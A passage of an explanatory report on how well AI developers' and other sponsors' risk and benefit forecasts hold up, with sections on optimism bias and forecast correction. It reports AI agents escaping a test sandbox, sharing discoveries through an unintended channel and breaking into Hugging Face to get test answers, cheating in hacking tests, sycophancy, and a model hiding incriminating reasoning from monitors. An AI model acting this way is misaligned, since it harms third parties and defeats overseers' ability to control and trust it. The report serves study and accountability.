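Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspecting a simulated test more often, in 9.6% of the tasks compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The last figure is an imperfect comparison because several different models had done the original work. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

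That check can remove only the suspicions that a model writes down. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so the monitor may have missed some suspicions and some misbehaviour. But OpenAI also found that Astra reasoned about how others would grade or monitor it almost equally often in real and simulated work. The best test would be to compare the 34 flags with the rate in Astra's real coding work, measured the same way.

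The safety and alignment chapters of the Astra card report the usual scores on difficult prompts, but they don't forecast rates for ChatGPT or compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with outcomes. The model safety part of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also reports such scores and has no section on forecast rates.

### Forecasts without private data

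Outsiders do not have OpenAI's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection, WildChat, could replace them. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

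The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When it was hidden from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference was not statistically significant.

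An outside auditor could therefore use public conversations to learn roughly which problems are common, but would often miss a doubling or halving in a problem's rate between models. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', since its conversations come from ChatGPT users. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI developers to measure how well public data predicts the behaviour of their own models. Only the developers can do this, because it requires a sample of real conversations from after the release.

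## Have AI developers' overall judgements of risk and benefit held up?

OpenAI's rate forecasts cover behaviours it had defined and could count. When companies release a model, they also make broader judgements, such as that an update is an improvement or that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. They rarely attach numbers to these judgements, so an auditor usually can't calculate a log ratio and has to compare a dated statement with what happened next. In the best-known cases the developers were mostly too optimistic, but many of these cases are well known because something went wrong.

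### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

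OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had expected a "fairly subtle update". Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

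None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between replies, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI therefore probably mistook some of the sycophancy for a benefit. It had also started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes contributed to the sycophancy. This training would tend to improve the model's A/B test results whether or not it made the model more useful.

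OpenAI overestimated the benefit of this update and missed a harm. Outsiders can't tell how large these errors were, because OpenAI's account omits the rates of sycophantic replies before and after the update. The company corrected the mistake quickly, changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and starting a rollback on Monday that took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

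### The GPT-5.6 card and the Hugging Face intrusion

In the GPT-5.6 system card of 9 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that in testing, the two larger models, Sol and Terra, were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". It rated their hacking ability "High" but not "Critical", the top level of its risk framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

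OpenAI had set Sol to search widely used, well-protected software for flaws for days at a time. Sol found promising flaws but never turned them into a complete attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, in which Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone had told it to attack.

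Two days after OpenAI published the card, AI agents it was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. They escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents behind the intrusion had started reaching the internet on 8 July, the day before the card came out. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

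OpenAI concluded in the technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This seems to contradict the card, but the circumstances were different. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. Sol's part was smaller, and in one case a Sol agent repeated an attack that had already worked. OpenAI had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the filters that protect its public products. The agents were taking a test, during which they shared discoveries through a channel OpenAI had not meant to give them.

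In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems to less than 1% of its original level. This is plausible, but OpenAI ran these experiments after the intrusion and has an interest in the result.

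One interpretation is that OpenAI underestimated the danger. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion, it wrote that the "theoretical capabilities" in AISI's tests "do apply in real-world settings". The agents also began with no access to Hugging Face, so in that respect they did something harder than AISI had said Sol could do. In a later test based on the incident, Sol without its safeguards targeted off-limits systems in 56% of attempts. By 1 September, OpenAI had rated its next model, Astra, as Critical.

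However, the success of a stronger model doesn't show that Sol could have done the same alone, and OpenAI continued to describe Sol as High after the intrusion. The sentence in the card reports a test result that may well be accurate. It would mislead only readers who took it as a forecast that OpenAI's models would not soon break into a well-defended company. The card also covered only models that OpenAI was about to release, so it would not have assessed the research model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never intended to release.

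The other interpretation is that developers measured the danger well enough but did not act on the measurements. Clayton Bax makes this argument in a blog post written with help from Anthropic's Claude (onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*). Most of the post concerns separate incidents at Anthropic and AISI. On 24 July, Anthropic published AISI's finding that three of its models could attack small networks with weak security. Within days, agents in one of AISI's tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Bax argues that nobody had used the finding to decide how securely to contain the models.

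OpenAI's technical report is better evidence for this interpretation than the blog post. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to the same hacking test and let it continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of a supporting system. They shut that system down, added protections and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was.

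The card also contained warnings about how the models behaved. Sol went beyond users' instructions more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. AISI caught it trying to cheat in 12% of samples in hacking tests. In one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. OpenAI had evidence that its models were skilled at hacking and that they sometimes broke the rules of a test. It seems to have underestimated the chance that they would use those skills to break the rules and escape the test environment.

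The second interpretation explains more of what happened, but OpenAI was still too optimistic. By resuming the tests, it implicitly predicted that the agents would stay contained, and they did not. OpenAI has since started rewriting its risk framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outside evaluators may struggle to catch such errors because they have little time. The head of one evaluation company said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that the time to test a model before release had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days.

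### Risks on model cards and harms in the news

A much larger study, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares the kinds of harm that developers mention with the kinds that occur. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Model cards are short descriptions that developers post with their models, and most are much less detailed than large companies' system cards. Only 14% of the collected cards had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. Most were unfilled templates.

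The researchers used an AI model to sort these risks, and 869 incidents from a public database of news reports, into seven categories. They compared both with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, which another team had already sorted by hand into the same categories. These are the shares for five of the categories:

| Type of harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
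|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about the other two categories. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% of the risks and 24% of incidents. Among the categories that made up a larger share of incidents than of mentioned risks, malicious use had the largest gap. It mostly meant fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers find these harms hard to foresee because the harms depend on what other people do with a model.

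The study shows which harms developers focus on, but not whether they underestimate harm overall. The percentages in each column add up to 100, so a developer who writes a lot about bias will have a smaller share for fraud, however good the fraud warning is. The incidents also mostly involve systems other than those the cards describe, and a hobbyist whose model labels bird photographs has no reason to warn about scams. Newspapers are more likely to report a fraud with a clear victim than a gradual loss of jobs, so the researchers may have been right to give economic harm more weight than it has in the incident database.

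### Time saved by AI coding tools

The clearest test of a predicted benefit comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they already worked on. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI for that task.

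The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecast would be 76 minutes with AI and the actual time 119, which is 57% longer. The log ratio for the time saved is undefined because the benefit was negative. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions than the programmers did, 39% for economists and 38% for machine learning specialists, some of them from leading AI companies. After the study, the programmers still estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

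These results describe AI tools from February to June 2025, used by a few people on large projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might well save time elsewhere, and that later models might do so even on these projects.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for ten programmers from the original study and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero (from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of between 5% and 25%, depending on the context, and 6% overall.

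The true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept out some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part at all. The original forecast of a 24% reduction is within the range for the returning programmers, so it may have been roughly right for the tools that came later in the year, though it was wrong for the tools they were using when they made it.

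People's own estimates remain hard to interpret. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. That trial was under way in March 2025, though the survey asked about value rather than speed.

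### The Epic sepsis model

The forecasters in METR's trial were users and outside experts, whereas the company selling the Epic sepsis model supplied its accuracy figures. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, offered hospitals a model that warned doctors when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83. This score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

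In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It scored 0.63, so its advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had reported. At an alert level that Epic recommended, the model flagged patients in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, and that the study had not accounted for this. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

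Epic's accuracy figures were too high for the Michigan hospital, but an inaccurate model can still help patients. In a randomised trial of about 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, doctors and pharmacists who saw the model's alerts gave antibiotics roughly 40 minutes sooner. The accuracy score is therefore a poor measure of the benefit hospitals were paying for, which was better treatment.

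### Harms that did not arrive

Developers have also predicted harms that did not occur, or at least not when they expected. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

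OpenAI had warned only that people could misuse GPT-2, without giving a probability, so the lack of misuse doesn't prove the warning wrong. The staged release may also have prevented some harm by giving researchers time to study the model and build tools to detect its writing. But in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. Spammers could have used this copy for more than two months before OpenAI released the original. If the delay had been the main thing preventing misuse, some sign of misuse would probably have appeared in those months.

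The warning looks more accurate over a longer period. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents in the database that Rao and colleagues used. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm, but it expected models to be good enough to cause much of it sooner than they were.

Predictions about the 2024 elections raise the same problem. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators that AI disinformation was a significant concern for the coming presidential election. Meta later reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers cannot find every fake. OpenAI had taken precautions, and reported that ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and other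 leading US politicians in the month before the US election. Nobody knows how many of those images would have deceived voters, or how many users went to another image generator.

Neither the GPT-2 warning nor the election warning included a forecast of how much harm to expect with the precautions in place, so the absence of harm could mean that the developers were too pessimistic or that the precautions worked.

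### Why these cases do not give a rate

A few well-known cases cannot show how often developers misjudge a release. Journalists and researchers write about releases that go wrong, and few people investigate those that go as expected. Overly pessimistic warnings also get less attention than accidents, so the known cases probably make developers look more optimistic than they are. Some harms may never be discovered, however, which would have the opposite effect.

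Even a complete list of updates provides little evidence when it is short, as with GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. If the sycophantic version was one of them, OpenAI withdrew one in five, but the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. The calculation also counts the other four as successes because OpenAI kept them, although they may have had smaller problems.

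The cases in this section are not independent either. The GPT-4o update, the GPT-5.6 card and the staged release of GPT-2 all came from OpenAI, so they are better evidence about that company than about the industry. Laws that require companies to report incidents will add to the record of outcomes, but calculating how often releases cause incidents also requires a count of the releases that caused none.

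## Why would forecasts lean towards optimism?

Approvers who pick the proposals that look best can produce an optimistic record, even if the forecasts were all honest and right on average. Critics tend to suspect that forecasters lied or fooled themselves when approved projects disappoint, but this selection alone can cause the disappointment.

### How approval makes unbiased forecasts look optimistic

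Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a choice among three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimate for each is right on average, but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

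Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if estimates are unbiased, choosing the option with the highest estimate never leads to underestimating its value on average. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the chosen option is worth no more than the best one. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best option, so it must average zero or more for the chosen option.

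The disappointment shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. If those values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and should still expect a disappointment of 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error.

The same thing happens when approvers weigh a benefit against a harm. Suppose true benefits and true harms are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and a variance of ½ each. Assessors estimate both with independent, unbiased errors, which are also normally distributed with a variance of ½. Approvers accept any proposal whose estimated benefit exceeds its estimated harm.

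estimated net gain = (true benefit + benefit error) − (true harm + harm error)

The variances of the four independent terms add up to 2, so the estimated net gain has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2. Approvers accept the half of the proposals with estimates above zero, and the average estimate among these is √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13. Because the four terms vary equally, each contributes a quarter of this, which is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. On average, an approved proposal has a true benefit 0.28 above the mean and a true harm 0.28 below it, but its forecast also overstates the benefit by 0.28 and understates the harm by 0.28. Half of the forecast net gain is therefore forecast error. Rejected proposals have the opposite errors on average, but nobody observes them.

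| Estimated net gain required | Share approved | Error in benefit | Error in harm | Forecast net gain | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | 50% | +0.28 | −0.28 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| More than 1.41 | 16% | +0.54 | −0.54 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| More than 2.83 | 2% | +0.84 | −0.84 | 3.36 | 1.68 |

A stricter threshold makes the forecasts look worse, although it selects better proposals.

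Errors in the benefit and harm estimates each add to the bias from selection in proportion to their variance. If harms are much harder to estimate than benefits, the forecasts for approved deployments will understate harms by more than they overstate benefits. Selection biases only the forecasts that influence the decision, so this optimism should appear only in the figures that approvers use.

Selection is more misleading when most proposals are harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers changes that each make an AI system 1 point worse, where the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. Someone who keeps only apparent improvements will reject most of these changes. But the accepted ones will have an average error of about 1.53 points, so a loss of 1 point will look, on average, like a gain of about half a point.

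Even an accurate forecasting model can overestimate the benefits of the option it rates highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but its top-rated option achieves nothing. Searching for the best option leads to a region with little data, where the model is badly wrong. The example is artificial, but proposals unlike anything tried before could pose the same problem.

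### The planning fallacy

Even before any selection takes place, honest forecasters can be biased towards optimism. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described the planning fallacy, in which planners concentrate on the details of their own case and neglect how similar cases turned out. A planner may expect a building to be ready on time because a strike, a late delivery and unusual weather are each unlikely, even though there is a substantial chance that at least one will happen. In the same way, reviewers who trust each protective measure at a mine could wrongly forecast no pollution. In *Delusions of success*, Lovallo and Kahneman (2003) argued that business executives also fall into the planning fallacy, routinely exaggerating the benefits of major initiatives and discounting the costs.

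If forecasts are optimistic because forecasters honestly misjudge, rejected proposals should be as optimistic as approved ones, and people should make the same mistake in private tasks where they have no one to persuade. There is good evidence for the second prediction. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes experiments by Buehler, Griffin and Ross in which psychology students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, 22 days longer than their "realistic" predictions. Nobody used these predictions to choose between theses, and the students had little to gain by misleading the researchers. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) also found that people often know their predictions are usually unrealistic and are still optimistic about the next task, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the error.

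Kahneman and Tversky also noted that planners often underestimate time or cost even when they face a penalty for it, which is hard to explain as deception.

Selection cannot explain why programmers in METR's trial of AI coding tools expected the tools to save them time when the tools actually slowed them down, because METR randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI. Economists and machine learning specialists were even more optimistic, although they had no plans of their own to defend, so their error must have had some other cause, such as too much confidence in the technology.

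Quick, clear feedback should reduce the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo give the example of weather forecasters, who get good feedback, have no reason to lie and make largely unbiased forecasts. They also cite a RAND study of 44 chemical plants that used new technology, which cost more than twice the first estimates to build. The same companies forecast the cost of conventional plants more accurately, although their incentives were similar. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues attribute the difference to experience, but selection could explain part of it, since estimates for new technology also have larger random errors.

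The planning fallacy explains railway delays better than it explains missed side effects. Experiments on the fallacy have mostly tested how well people predict the time their own work will take, so they provide little evidence on whether people underestimate harm to strangers.

### Deception or selection?

Some forecasters knowingly give wrong figures, a practice called strategic misrepresentation. The transport scholar Martin Wachs drew planners' attention to it in the late 1980s, and Bent Flyvbjerg has since become the best-known researcher on the subject. A city that wants a national grant gains by understating costs and overstating benefits, because taxpayers elsewhere will pay much of the bill. The politicians responsible may also have left office before anyone can check the forecasts.

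The Sydney Opera House was first budgeted at 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, more than 14 times as much. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, said that politicians had published a budget only an eighth of the real one to win approval. If so, the real budget was about 56 million, and the final cost was 1.8 times that. Utzon was defending his father, who had received much of the blame, but his account shows how deception and ordinary error can both contribute to one overrun.

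Misrepresentation should be greatest where sponsors compete for other people's money. In many countries, rail projects compete for discretionary grants, while road agencies receive a block of money to divide up. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also cite interviews in which British officials, planners and consultants described strong incentives to make projects look good. One said that planners often know the budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians.

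These statements are the best evidence of deception because they concern what forecasters knew, but people may hide their own dishonesty or blame a bad forecast on someone else's. The difference between rail and road errors is weaker evidence because it could have other causes. Competition for grants also makes selection stricter, and cities build railways less often than roads, so they have less chance to learn.

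Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes should scatter around zero, so a consistent bias must have another cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) tested this argument in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, using the 461 road and rail projects that competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the appraised costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors to create unbiased forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios.

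When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and their forecast benefits were about 15% too high. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to about 30%. In another simulation, the researchers made ten copies of the project list, used errors of 40% and selected a tenth of the projects. Costs were then almost 40% above forecast, close to the average overrun in Flyvbjerg and Bester's worldwide sample.

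Even with large errors, the selected projects still had a much higher average benefit-cost ratio than the whole list. Noisy forecasts can therefore be useful for ranking projects, even if nobody should take them literally.

The simulation shows that a biased record doesn't prove biased forecasting. But it doesn't establish that Swedish or other forecasters were honest, because the size of the random errors was assumed and nobody had outcomes for rejected projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs and say there is substantial evidence for it.

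Selection alone also does not easily explain some of the results for railways. Nine out of ten rail forecasts in the 2005 study overestimated passenger numbers. In the worked example above, where approvers accept half of all proposals, only two thirds of the approved ones have overstated benefits. That share would reach nine in ten only if approvers accepted about one proposal in 33. Larger errors alone would not raise it that far, because if approvers still accepted half of all proposals, and errors in benefits and harms were equally large, at most three quarters of the approved ones would have overstated benefits.

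Other evidence counts against a psychological explanation but doesn't distinguish deception from selection. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes how passenger forecasts for US public transport became more accurate after officials gave them less weight in funding decisions. If the planning fallacy were the only cause, accuracy would not depend on how officials used the forecasts. But when a forecast matters less, sponsors have less reason to slant it, and approvers are less likely to select a project because its forecast happened to be too high. Shorter construction times may also have improved accuracy.

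Sweden's cost estimates follow a similar pattern. Average errors are large when projects compete for a place in the national plan and small at the final go-ahead, when the government rarely cancels a project. Early estimates are also less certain because engineers have done less design work, so any of the three explanations would make this pattern likely.

A better test would be to commission a second, independent estimate for every proposal in a competition before anyone chooses the winners. The two sets of estimates should agree on average if the sponsors are honest and unbiased, but the second set should be less favourable, even for the proposals that lose, if the sponsors slant their figures. The test would be imperfect because sponsors usually drop unpromising ideas before paying for an appraisal, and this informal selection also favours ideas that were overestimated by chance.

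### When the proponent pays

An assessor who depends on the proponent for work has a reason to be optimistic even if no one tells them what to write. A manager interviewed for Flyvbjerg's research said that most decent consultants will reject obviously bad projects, but that many have an incentive to keep a project alive when the case is less clear.

Proponents can also get a favourable assessment from honest consultants by asking several for estimates and submitting only the most favourable one. With three unbiased consultants, the submitted estimate will be too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average, by the same arithmetic as in Smith and Winkler's example.

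If forecasts are optimistic because of who pays for them, those paid for by a proposal's opponents should be pessimistic. The sulphur dioxide programme is consistent with this, since industry overestimated its cost by much more than the EPA did. But industry and the EPA may also have had different information. A convincing test would have assessors paid by different parties forecast the same proposal, and none of the follow-up studies of public works, regulations or mines did this.

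### Publication bias

Assessors often base their forecasts on published research, which can be misleading even if they read it carefully. Researchers are more likely to write up trials with significant effects, and journals are more likely to publish them. This is another form of selection, which affects the evidence before anyone makes a proposal.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured how publication bias affects estimates of how well nudges work. Nudges are small changes, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that encourage people to act without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial by two large US "nudge units", which test such changes for government agencies, and compared 126 of these trials with 26 from academic journals.

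| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials (nudges tested) | 26 (74) | 126 (241) |
| Typical number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in take-up, percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

An official who used the journal average to forecast the effect of a government nudge would therefore overestimate it by a factor of about six (a log ratio of +1.83). The nudges still worked, and they could easily be worthwhile at a cost close to zero.

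Publication bias should leave a gap in the results just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the journal sample, more than four times as many trials fell just above the threshold as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers were a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial with no significant results as one with them. They calculate that the average effect in the journals would have been 3.9 points without this bias, instead of 8.7.

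They attribute about 70% of the difference between the two samples to publication bias, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges. For example, academic trials more often involved personal contact. Small trials alone would not bias the average, but those that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, as happens in drug trials.

The 70% is quite uncertain. The estimate of 3.9 has a standard error of 1.9, so its rough 95% range is 0.2 to 7.6. An earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, attributed the whole gap to publication bias. The nudge units also did not repeat the academic trials exactly, so journals may have published some nudges because they were better. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) uses 123 trials to examine why effects vary between settings, including how motivated people were to begin with.

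DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the results of the nudge units' trials. The typical academic expected an average effect of 4.0 points, almost three times the true figure, while the typical practitioner expected 1.95. Practitioners see results that never reach a journal, so their forecasts should be more accurate if missing evidence causes much of the optimism. They may also have learned from experience that effects are small.

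Publication bias can distort estimates of harm in either direction. If journals prefer significant results, published studies may exaggerate a harm that they set out to find. But articles about drug trials often leave out adverse events, which makes harms look smaller.

### Looking for benefits and stumbling on harms

Proponents know what benefit they want, so they can name it in advance and design a study large enough to measure it. Harms may be rare or unforeseen, or may take years to appear. One interviewee in Flyvbjerg's research said that promoters need to "demonstrate all the benefits" because risks get little attention in the system.

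Suppose a review correctly forecasts five harms costing £10 million each but leaves out five others costing £2 million each. Every forecast in the review has a log ratio of zero, yet the review understates the total harm by a sixth. If this mechanism is at work, forecasts should be reasonably accurate for the harms that assessors looked for and far off for the rest. Independent assessors should also miss many of the same harms, and studies with more subjects and longer follow-up should reveal them.

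The record for drugs fits this explanation well. Regulators with no stake in a drug's sales still miss serious side effects, partly because of the rule of three, and new warnings often come years after approval. OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy fits only partly, because its staff had thought of the risk and discussed it.

A failure to foresee harms explains the errors in environmental reviews less well. British auditors found very few unpredicted impacts, and the reviewers at the Grouse Creek gold mine had said that cyanide might leak. Their main error was trusting the liner and drains to prevent it, which looks more like a result of the planning fallacy or a wish to see the mine approved.

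Nobody can list every unexpected benefit either, and any omission makes an assessment too pessimistic. But before approval, a proponent has a strong reason to search for extra benefits and much less reason to search for extra harms.

### What pushes forecasts towards pessimism

Many safety assessments use deliberately cautious inputs, and the caution compounds. Suppose an assessor calculates the risk from a chemical by multiplying three independent, equally uncertain inputs: how much escapes, how much people absorb and how toxic it is. For each input, the assessor picks a value that the true one has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the inputs are lognormal, as is commonly assumed for such quantities, the true risk has only about a 1.3% chance of exceeding the estimate. Such an estimate is a sensible basis for a safety limit but a poor forecast. Unlike general gloominess, this kind of pessimism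 should disappear when the assessor recalculates with central values.

Fear of blame could have a similar effect. A manufacturer is more likely to be sued for leaving a real side effect off a label than for listing one its drug doesn't cause. We would then expect labels to list many side effects that the drugs don't cause. The FDA adds boxed warnings much more often than it removes them, which is consistent with this, though officials may simply be cautious for the sake of patients.

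However, legal risk can also make forecasts less cautious. TransportXtra's *Admitting uncertainty 'may not be wise'* (2021) covers an Institute for Government report on British transport policy, which warned that promoters could face more legal challenges if they were more honest about uncertain demand. Promoters who fear a challenge may therefore publish a single confident forecast instead of a cautious range.

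Opponents also produce forecasts, and theirs tend to exaggerate harm. This may explain why cost errors differ between public works and regulations. The contractors and consultants who know most about the cost of a tunnel usually benefit if it goes ahead. But an agency writing a pollution rule has to get much of its data from the companies that know most about the rule's cost, and those companies usually want to stop it.

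For regulations, selection and an agency's enthusiasm for its own rule would both tend to make cost forecasts too low, while industry data would make them too high. If these effects roughly cancel, some cost forecasts would be too high and others too low, as happened for federal rules once the appliance standards were excluded. When companies concentrate on disputing costs, nothing similar offsets the optimism in benefit forecasts, and nearly all of the inaccurate benefit forecasts in the 2005 report were too high. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by comparing forecasts based on industry data with independent forecasts for the same rules.

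## Which corrections before approval work?

If similar forecasts have usually erred in the same direction, approvers can adjust the next one by the usual error, even if they don't know whether past sponsors were dishonest, overconfident or just lucky to be selected. Other methods deal with noisy or vague forecasts, harms too rare to test for, and assessors with a stake in the answer. A randomised experiment supports at least one of these methods, but for others there is almost no evidence that they reduce error.

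### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, compares each project's outcome with its forecast to get a distribution of past errors, and raises the new estimate until the risk of an overrun falls to a level the approver accepts. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that Britain has required the method for major projects since 2003. The American Planning Association has recommended it, but it is not widely used in the United States.

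The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled these distributions for Britain's Department for Transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). Suppose the final business case for a railway estimates a cost of £500 million before any allowance for risk. Half of the 355 past rail projects overran by 19% or less, and 80% overran by 60% or less, so a budget of £595 million should have an even chance of being enough, and £800 million an 80% chance. The average overrun was 30%, so the expected cost is £650 million.

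Forecast benefits need correcting too. Rail projects delivered on average 25% less benefit than forecast, so a forecast of £750 million becomes about £563 million. With both costs and benefits corrected, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.87.

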